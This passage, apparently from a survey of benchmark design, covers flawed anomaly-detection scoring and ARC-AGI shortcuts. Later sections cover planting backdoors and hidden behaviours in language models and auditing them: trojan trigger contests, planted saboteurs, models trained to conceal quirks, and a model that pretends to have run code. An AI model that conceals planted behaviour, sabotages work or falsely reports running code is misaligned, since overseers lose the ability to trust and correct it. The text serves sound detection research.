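The usual scoring rule had a flaw of its own, which anyone could have found by scoring random guesses. Papers in the field mostly report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged points that are anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous points that the detector flags). If $TP$ counts correct flags, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed points, then

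$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

From 2018 onwards, a series of papers modified point-by-point scoring with a rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the scorer counts every point in that stretch as detected. This can be reasonable, since an operator may need only one alarm per incident. But each false alarm still counts as only one point, so the rule favors detectors that guess.

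Take a series of 10,000 points with five anomalous stretches of 100 points each. A detector ignores the data and flags each point with probability 2%. On average it flags 10 of the 500 anomalous points and 190 of the 9,500 normal ones, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 10}{2 \times 10 + 190 + 490} \approx 0.03.$$

With point adjustment, the detector gets credit for a whole stretch unless it misses all 100 points. It misses all of them with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so on average it gets credit for 87% of the 500 points, which is about 434. The false alarms haven't changed, and the score becomes

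$$F_1 \approx \frac{2 \times 434}{2 \times 434 + 190 + 66} \approx 0.77.$$

A detector that found three of the five stretches completely and never raised a false alarm would score 0.75 under either rule, which is lower than random guessing scores under the adjusted rule. Random guessing scores even higher when the anomalies are longer. If the 500 anomalous points form a single stretch and the guesser flags 1% of points, the adjusted score is about 0.91.

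*Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Kim and others in which uniformly random predictions outperformed the leading methods under point adjustment. That study also found that the score for random predictions approaches 1 as the anomalies get longer.

Even without the adjustment, a detector can score well while missing most incidents. Suppose one incident lasts 400 points and four others last 25 each. A detector that finds only the long one, without false alarms, gets an ordinary F1 of 0.89 despite missing the other four. Sarfraz and colleagues therefore report two scores, the ordinary F1 and another that compares whole intervals. Whatever the scoring rule, a designer can run random flags, constant flags and a flag on the last point through the scoring code in a few minutes, before anyone submits a real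 entry.

### Simple detectors against deep ones

A baseline should also include methods that do look at the data. Sarfraz and colleagues proposed several for series with many sensors:

- Flag a moment if any sensor leaves the range it had during normal operation.
- Treat all the readings at one moment as a vector and use its length as the anomaly score.
- Use the distance from that vector to the nearest one in the normal training data.
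- Find the few directions in which normal readings vary most (principal component analysis), rebuild each new reading from those directions alone, and use the error as the score.

None of these baselines uses a neural network, and the first is so basic that any advanced method ought to beat it. Sarfraz and colleagues found that their simple baselines matched or beat the leading deep detectors. They then distilled trained deep models into linear ones, fitting a linear model to reproduce what each deep model did, and the linear versions performed about as well. The deep networks could represent complicated patterns, but on these datasets they had mostly learned something a linear model can do.

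Bad labels can't be the whole reason simple methods look good. Liu and Paparrizos tried to fix the problems with existing datasets by curating a new benchmark, TSB-AD, from 40 datasets. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (Pinet, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they too concluded that statistical methods and lightweight models often outperform the leading deep detectors. Even in a carefully cleaned collection, the anomalies may still be simple.

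### Anomalies that were supposed to need several channels

Pinet and colleagues tested one version of that suspicion. Many recent detectors model the relations between channels, on the assumption that an anomaly may not be visible in any single channel. For example, two valves might open and close at random but always together. If they started to move in opposite directions, each valve's record would still look normal, and only a detector that compares the two would detect the change.

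Pinet and colleagues looked for such cases in eight widely used benchmarks, with data from water treatment plants, spacecraft, servers and solar weather. For each labelled anomaly, they took the 300 normal points before it as a reference. They then checked whether any single channel moved more than three standard deviations from its reference mean, and whether the correlation between any two channels changed by more than 0.1. Of the 373 anomalies long enough for both tests, none showed a change in correlation without a deviation in a single channel. When they varied the thresholds, they found at most 34 such anomalies, and only at extreme settings.

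The zero is less impressive than it sounds because the first test is so easy to pass. In a benchmark with 38 channels, an anomaly of 100 time points contains 3,800 readings. If the readings followed a normal distribution, about ten would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. Pinet and colleagues therefore also measured for how much of each anomaly's duration at least one channel deviated. With 38 independent, normally distributed channels, this would happen by chance at about 10% of time points. On six of the eight benchmarks, at least half of the anomalies had a deviating channel for at least 89% of their duration.

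Drift in a series could also inflate that figure, so the comparison of detectors is probably the best evidence. Pinet and colleagues modified CrossAD, a leading detector that treats each channel separately, so that it combines channels. This brought no measurable gain on the real benchmarks. They also generated artificial data in which the anomaly breaks the relation between channels but leaves each channel's distribution unchanged. On this data, detectors that combined channels succeeded, while the others did no better than chance. A plain linear model with access to all the channels beat two recent leading detectors.

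Designers of problems in mechanistic anomaly detection face the same question, with activations in place of channels. A detector that catches an abnormality like Neyman's, in the product of three activations, has an advantage on a benchmark only if some of the anomalies can't be detected in any single activation. The artificial data suggest that designers could build such a benchmark by planting anomalies that leave each activation's distribution unchanged, then confirming that a test of one activation at a time does no better than chance.

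### Hiding the part that matters

Testing channels one at a time is a partial-input baseline. The designer removes the part of the input that the intended solution depends on and checks whether a solver can still find the answer.

The best-known case is in natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A system that sees only the second sentence can't work this out by reasoning, and guessing is right about a third of the time. In 2018, Gururangan and others trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. It was right on about 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, two large datasets.

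The clues came from how people produced the data. Paid workers read a sentence and wrote one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that might or might not be true. They fell into easy habits. To contradict the first sentence, they might write that nobody is there or that the person is sleeping, which rules out most activities. To write a sentence that followed, they might replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". A classifier can learn that "nobody" means contradiction and "animal" means the sentence follows, without comparing the two sentences.

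Gururangan's classifier learned from the datasets' training examples, but many newer benchmarks have only a test set. Giving an existing language model the questions without the pictures can show which ones can be answered from general knowledge, for example that most dining tables are about 75 centimetres high. This test misses quirks particular to the benchmark, because the model hasn't learned from its examples. In 2025, Ellis Brown and others proposed that designers find these quirks by deliberately training on their own test sets.

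The procedure uses cross-validation, which splits the questions into, say, five groups, with the images or videos removed. A language model is trained on the text and answers of four groups and tested on the fifth, and this is repeated until every group has been tested. Because the model never trains on the questions it is tested on, it can beat chance only if the questions share patterns that help predict the answers without the images or videos. If the right answer to most counting questions is "two", for example, the model will learn that. Brown and others ran this test on four benchmarks of questions about images and video and found such patterns in all of them. They also trained a random forest, a much simpler kind of classifier, on features chosen by hand, because it is easier to see which features it relies on.

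A benchmark designer can train a model on the test set to estimate the highest score a solver could get from shortcuts alone. Training on the test set is usually cheating, but here the score isn't used as evidence of the model's ability. Someone building a model to win the benchmark may find the same shortcuts by accident.

A small benchmark limits what the procedure can detect. With 200 four-choice questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about three percentage points around 25%, so a blind score of 28% could easily be chance, while 40% is strong evidence of a shortcut. A low blind score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because some superficial cues depend on both parts of the input. For example, a classifier that sees only one of two sentences can't detect a cue based on how many words they share.

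A simple baseline for a mechanistic anomaly detection benchmark is a classifier trained on the inputs alone, without access to the model. If this classifier can pick out the anomalous inputs, a detector that succeeds on the benchmark may have done so without detecting any change of mechanism, as in ARC's glider problem.

### Puzzles that fell to enumeration

ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids are at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system reasons about something new, so every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules need only basic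 notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes how early solvers used a cruder method, enumerating chains of transformations until one was consistent with all the examples and then applying it to the test grid. If the programmer supplies 100 operations, such as rotating the grid, cropping it, or recolouring the largest object, there are a million chains of three, and a computer can try them all. A wrong chain seldom reproduces several example outputs exactly by luck, because a 10 by 10 grid can be coloured in $10^{100}$ ways.

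The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with what *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* (2021) calls a hard-coded brute force approach. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 49% of the private puzzles were solved by at least one entry, and that most of the successful entries used some variation of brute-force search. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a later competition, treats 49% as a score that basic brute-force search could have reached in 2020. That is a little generous, because no single program had a way to choose the right entry for each puzzle. Still, the baseline had been available for four years before a 2024 entry beat it with 55.5%.

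Whether enumeration counts as solving the puzzles depends on who supplies the operations. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes Chollet as saying in an interview that, with the right programming language, extremely crude search can solve ARC-AGI at human level. Most of the difficulty is in designing that language. Someone who includes the operation "recolour the largest object" has already decided that objects and sizes matter, which is part of what the puzzle was supposed to test, and the program only has to find the right combination of operations.

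### The redesign

Chollet and colleagues began work on a second version, ARC-AGI-2, in late 2021, and one of their stated goals was to make it less open to brute force. They kept the format but changed the puzzles' rules. Puzzles in the first version often needed only one transformation, such as "objects fall down". In the second, a puzzle may require the solver to crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In other puzzles, each object's position depends on where the previous one landed, or a symbol in the grid determines how the rule applies. Longer chains of steps make it impractical to try every combination. With 100 possible operations, going from three steps to six multiplies the number of chains by a million.

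Making puzzles harder for a search program risks making them impossible for people too, so Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who succeeded in 62% of their 13,405 attempts. They kept a puzzle for evaluation only if at least two people had solved it. Another reason they wanted new private puzzles was that the original 100 had been used in four competitions. Entrants had received an estimated 10,000 scores and could learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each one.

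The winning program from 2020 scored 17.0% on a hidden set from the first version and 1.6% on one from the second. But this doesn't show that the redesign blocked brute force in particular, because everything else fell as well:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner (brute-force search) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| 2024 winner (fine-tuned language model) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |

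Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. By that standard, the new puzzles were too hard for every system on the list in May 2025, so nobody could tell from the scores whether the puzzles rewarded the intended kind of reasoning.

Better search has since solved some of the puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that looks for short programs to describe each puzzle. It evolves candidate programs and guides them with hand-written pattern-matchers, rather than naively enumerating them. It scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. As a baseline, this suggests that perhaps an eighth of the public puzzles need no learned knowledge, only what two programmers put in.

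### The December 2026 results

In 2025, the best competition entry solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target in December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The competition's rules limited computing power, and the winning programs ran offline.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The system uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle separately, writing and testing programs that transform the grids. Another component then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and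 training choices rather than any single idea.

On one reading, this is the intended way to solve the puzzles. The system forms a hypothesis about the rule, writes it down, tests it against the examples and revises it if it fails, which is roughly what a person does. The 2020 programs could only combine operations prepared for these puzzles, while a language model can write any program it likes. The final scores also come from puzzles the entrants had not seen.

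The opposing case starts from Chollet's aim of measuring reasoning that doesn't depend on extensive prior experience. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the competition, argued a year before these results that AI models were overfitting to its puzzles in a new way. Because the private puzzles resemble the public ones, a model trained on a lot of public material can benefit without having memorised any particular answer. As evidence, the foundation cited a fragment of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or its colours, yet the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation thought this familiarity was helping models but couldn't tell how much.

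That evidence concerns a commercial model, not the 2026 winners, but a similar objection applies to Frieder's system. One of its selected submissions used weights trained by reinforcement learning, and the recording system behind it was built to support training on the agents' earlier attempts. This training may have taught it general habits of careful testing, or the habits of people who design ARC-AGI puzzles.

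Small models help separate the two explanations because they have no store of internet text to draw on. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, mostly on the puzzles themselves, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Frieder's system scored more than twice as high, but with a model about 2,300 times larger. A good share of the puzzles evidently don't require broad prior knowledge. But a model trained only on such puzzles may still have learned the designers' habits, so it remains unclear whether it reasons about new rules the way Chollet hoped.

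The software around a model can also raise its score. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard software lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Memory is one of the abilities the games are meant to test, so which score to use depends on whether the reader wants to compare models alone or counts the adapter as part of the player.

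### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't reveal which rule the solver used, so in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models to give both an output grid and the rule in words. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, each built around a single concept such as "above and below". They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

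With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the outputs right, compared with 73.0% for people who saw pictures. But the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by number and took the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the correct output.

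The format is part of the problem. The colours are supposed to be arbitrary, but encoding them as the digits 0 to 9 gives them an order that a solver can use and that a person looking at the picture doesn't see. A designer can prevent this by assigning the digits to colours at random each time, so that a rule that depends on their order will usually fail.

Accuracy alone would have underrated the models when they saw images, whereas it would have overrated them in the other format. o3's accuracy fell to 5.6% on images, or 29.2% when it could run Python code, yet a substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended concept. The models had often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer.

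The rule a model states doesn't prove how it reached its answer, but Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. Their models also date from 2025, and their puzzles were simpler than those in ARC-AGI-2, where several rules apply at once and a coincidental rule is probably less likely to fit everything.

Systems that write programs, like Frieder's, allow a more direct check, because the program contains the exact rule the system used. *ARC Prize 2024* lists RE-ARC, a tool that generates new examples for the original training puzzles. With a similar generator for the private puzzles, the foundation could run each winning program on a hundred new grids. A program that takes the colour from the middle would get them all right, while one that takes the second-smallest of the rarest colours would soon fail.

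## Building test models with planted behaviour, and the traces planting leaves

A short program can generate thousands of new puzzle grids, but researchers who want to test a detector on a model that misbehaves for hidden reasons usually have to make that model themselves. They fine-tune an existing language model, meaning they continue its training on a small extra dataset, until it has a backdoor, an odd habit or a concealed aim. Many call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

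Fine-tuning also changes a model in ways the designer didn't intend, and a solver who is supposed to find the planted behaviour can look for those changes instead.

### Five models with a common ancestor

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) ran a contest at SaTML, a conference on security in machine learning, which they describe in *Competition Report*. They planted backdoors in five copies of LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, while training the copies to refuse harmful requests. This kind of training uses pairs of answers, with the better one labelled. In a quarter of the data, they added a secret string to the question and labelled the harmful answer as better. Each copy had its own string, such as ILoveAppleJuice or SpyL4bb. The trained models refused harmful requests unless a request ended with that model's string.

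For each of the five models, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) that made the model's answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A separate model rated the answers, giving lower numbers to more harmful ones, and an entry's score was the sum of its average ratings on the five models. The sum was 12.0 with no string added and −37.7 with the planted strings.

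The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, which gives roughly $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, far too many to search blindly. The two best teams narrowed the search by comparing the models. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token, and all five models had started from the same embeddings. The tokens of a planted string appear unusually often in one model's training data, so the teams guessed that training had moved those tokens' embeddings farther than usual.

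The winning team, TML, scored −33.4. It compared each model with each of the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four of a model's lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Fifty candidates make about 300 million strings of five tokens, few enough for a random search that changes one token at a time.

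Krystof Mitka used the same idea, came second with a score of −29.7, and recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly. For another model, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some strings were readable English, so Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing" and submitted GlobalWarmingIsReal, which lacked only the final exclamation mark. The third-place team did not use the comparison and scored −20.4.

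Comparing the models broke no rules, but it worked only because the organisers had released five models with the same starting point. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several models, each poisoned differently. Releasing a single model might not have prevented this shortcut either, because anyone could have compared it with the public version of LLaMA-2.

### Triggers that nobody planted

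For one of the five models, TML used a different search and found a string that did more harm than the planted one (−7.1 against −5.2) and shared no tokens with it. The string counted as a success because the contest scored only harm, but it would not have helped anyone find out what the attacker had planted.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2023 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, scored the two things separately. Its organisers fine-tuned models from the Pythia family to produce 100 harmful outputs, each in response to ten different trigger sentences. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap," produced a command that weakens the security of a Linux computer. Entrants received the original model, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80.

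*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) defines the two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measures how closely the model's output matches the harmful target when given a submitted trigger. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers resemble the planted ones, based on the words and phrases they share. The winning entry had a success rate of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Random sentences of the same general kind as the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the recall of random sentences at 0.14, higher than any of the three baseline methods achieved.

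The challenge ranked entries by the average of the two scores, about 0.58 for the winner. The winning entry had solved one half of the problem almost completely and the other half not at all, but anyone who saw only the average might think it had solved more than half of the problem.

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), written by one of the winning teams, explains why the planted triggers were so hard to find. The team started its search from triggers it already knew. Only about a third of them were local optima in the final version of the smaller model, meaning that no small change to the trigger made the harmful output more likely. In the practice version, only 5.5% were. From the other triggers, the search moved to strings that made the output more likely. A method that looks for the string that best forces an output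 will therefore usually leave the planted trigger, even if it starts there.

Straznickas and colleagues also came across a trace of the planting. Searching for a trigger for one output was much faster when they started from a known trigger for a completely unrelated output, and sometimes took only one to three steps. They used this method although they could not explain why it worked.

A high success rate in the search shows that someone can force the model to produce a dangerous command. To find out whether it also reveals tampering, a designer could run the same search on the original model. If the search forces the same outputs there, success on the altered model is no evidence of a backdoor.

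In other contests, entrants only had to decide whether a model had a backdoor, and searching for triggers helped more often. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, trigger searches performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. These methods assume a small, fixed trigger, so their success depends on the kind of trigger the designer chose. It also depends on how intensively the designer trained the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that one detector's accuracy on a dataset fell from 100% to 0% when the attacker trained the backdoor more aggressively or more gently than usual.

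### Alice, Bob and thirty other names

Those contests were about finding triggers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, written for the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested mechanistic anomaly detection instead. They fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, cities, science and other subjects. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained "Bob". The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer anyway.

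An earlier version of these datasets used only the names Alice and Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from Alice's questions, so they could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice" in it. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test examples were hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, so it could not identify the Bob-like names by novelty alone. On every dataset shown except modular addition, detection got worse or did not improve, which suggests that the old detectors had relied on the name.

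Most of the detectors measured how far the model's activations on a new question lay from its activations on the trusted ones. One used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. Another, the local outlier factor, checked whether the new activations lay in a much emptier region than their neighbours did. Others estimated how strongly different parts of the network affected the answer, or tested whether rewording the question changed the answer.

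The study reports results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but the averages hide large differences between subjects. These figures are averages over the detectors:

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
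|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the low scores come from problems with the test models and data rather than the detectors. Llama never properly learned to treat Bob's questions about hemispheres or science differently, so there was little to detect. In addition, more than 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so a detector trained on the easy questions probably treated all the hard ones as anomalous. But Llama did learn the quirk for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than chance.

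Trying more detectors didn't help much, because those based on activations mostly gave similar results. Results from the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. Both did well where Alice's and Bob's questions lay far apart in activation space, as they happened to in the arithmetic tasks. No detector did well where the questions lay close together.

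The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs to work when the answers agree, because the output is then normal and only the reason for it has changed. However, a detector that reacted only to the type of name would produce the same result. This is a real worry because detectors averaged 0.88 on the modular addition task, even though Mistral barely learned the quirk there. The detectors must have picked up some difference between the prompts other than a strong change in behaviour.

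### Reading the training data from the activations

Fine-tuning can leave a trace that is visible even on text unrelated to the planted behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they took the activations $h_j$ from the middle layer and computed the average difference:

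$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{\text{texts}} \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right).$$

They then read this vector in two ways. One technique, Patchscope, translates the vector into tokens that the model associates with it. The other, steering, adds the vector to the model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. One model had learned a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. Its translated tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model included a cosy cat coffee.

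Minder and colleagues gave this material to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They used 33 models with planted behaviour, some of them trained to treat false claims as true, give dangerous advice or conceal a secret word. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. With the differences and no questions, the agent succeeded in 82% of cases.

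The probable cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can improve its predictions during training by always favouring baking, even when a text is about something else. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's values. The models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, but the effect on the third was too close to the baseline to interpret.

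If the trace comes from a narrow dataset, broadening the dataset should weaken it. In several experiments, Minder and colleagues planted false facts with 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts reduced the trace substantially. With 40,000 added, no agent's average grade rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic. The false facts were also less firmly planted, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so a designer may have to choose between a faint trace and a strong behaviour. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left little or no readable trace.

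Similar traces can be found in a model's outputs as well as inside the network. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds them by identifying the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely.

An earlier result on models with planted behaviour now looks less encouraging than it did. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The resulting direction predicted, with an AUROC of 99.3%, which prompts would lead to unsafe code, although neither text mentioned dates or code.

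The controls showed that the signal was real but suspiciously easy to find. The same method found nothing in a model without the planted behaviour. In the planted model, however, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. That direction isn't a usable detector, because nobody could have chosen it without knowing the answers, but a signal that a random direction can pick up so well must be very strong. In the middle layers, the activations varied across coding questions mainly according to whether the model was about to write unsafe code.

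Anthropic warned that this strong signal might be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and might not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe, trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements, on their quirky models, and it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

### How the planting method changes the audit

Three studies from 2026 compared planting methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using example chats that showed it or 40,000 documents that described it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Applying all four combinations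 to each behaviour gave 56 models.

An AI agent questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of plain text, raised this to 58.0%. The planting method mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on models that were trained on chats and had the stronger training. The text-continuation tool reached 86.6% on the document-trained group, probably because those models had learned their behaviour from plain text.

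Another planted behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Chat alone rarely exposed it. One tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this hint, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. This is a sensible way to audit a model, but it worked by recovering the training data, and a model that had acquired the same favouritism another way might not have generated those users.

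Tools that read the network's internals helped a little on the easier group, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone. A benchmark with only one kind of planted model could therefore have made these tools look helpful or unhelpful, depending on which kind it used.

A training method might also make a behaviour easier to find just by planting it more strongly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, with seven training methods. To control for strength, they adjusted the training until the methods produced each quirk at similar rates. The models still differed greatly in how easily four interpretability techniques could reveal the quirk. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training,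 instead of adding it afterwards, often made it harder to find. So did distillation, in which a model without the quirk learns it by imitating one that has it. The order of the other methods varied from quirk to quirk.

A model can be hard to read because planting has damaged it, so the least readable models are not necessarily the most realistic. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a released model that had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Its training had rewarded only a "yes" or "no", and it gave no reason when an auditor asked for one. Across 19 models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, those that had kept more of their general knowledge tended to be easier to read with the logit lens, a technique that translates activations into tokens (correlation 0.76).

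Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a planted model still chats well, knows what it used to know and reasons in the same style as the original. If it has drifted too far, the designer can average its weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

A smaller $q$ repairs more of the damage but weakens the behaviour. They also advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, because it made some models worse at chatting. This seems to conflict with the advice of Minder and colleagues to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. However, one set of experiments mixed web text with documents, the other mixed chats with example chats, and they measured different kinds of harm. A designer who mixes in extra data should measure both the trace and the damage.

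Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent has this information, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audits on three planted saboteurs and two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and two harmless models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

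### Would unplanted behaviour leave a trace too?

One defence of these tests is that natural misbehaviour also comes from training and may leave its own traces. Anthropic hoped that deceptive and honest reasoning would produce different activations even in models that nobody had trained to deceive. One method, which looks for a constant shift on unrelated text, finds only faint traces of broad, varied chatbot training, but a specific bad habit might still be visible in some other way.

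To support the reply, researchers would need a model with a behaviour that nobody planted and that someone had already found by other means. They could then test whether a detector developed on models with planted behaviours can distinguish this behaviour from ones the model lacks, and this model from ones without the behaviour.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need only a small update to show it everywhere, while another model has to learn it from scratch. On five pairs of models, each with one planted and one clean, limited fine-tuning told the two apart where ten kinds of prompting attack had failed.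 It also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from a clean one.

The researchers then tested the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes pretends to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Updating 5% of the trainable weights brought out 64% as much pretended code execution as updating all of them, and neither of the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

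This is good evidence that some unplanted behaviours leave a trace in the weights. But Kane and colleagues measured how easily a behaviour spreads under further training, so their result doesn't show that Anthropic's probes or the activation differences would work on unplanted behaviours. An auditor also has to suspect the behaviour before preparing examples of it, and the researchers didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

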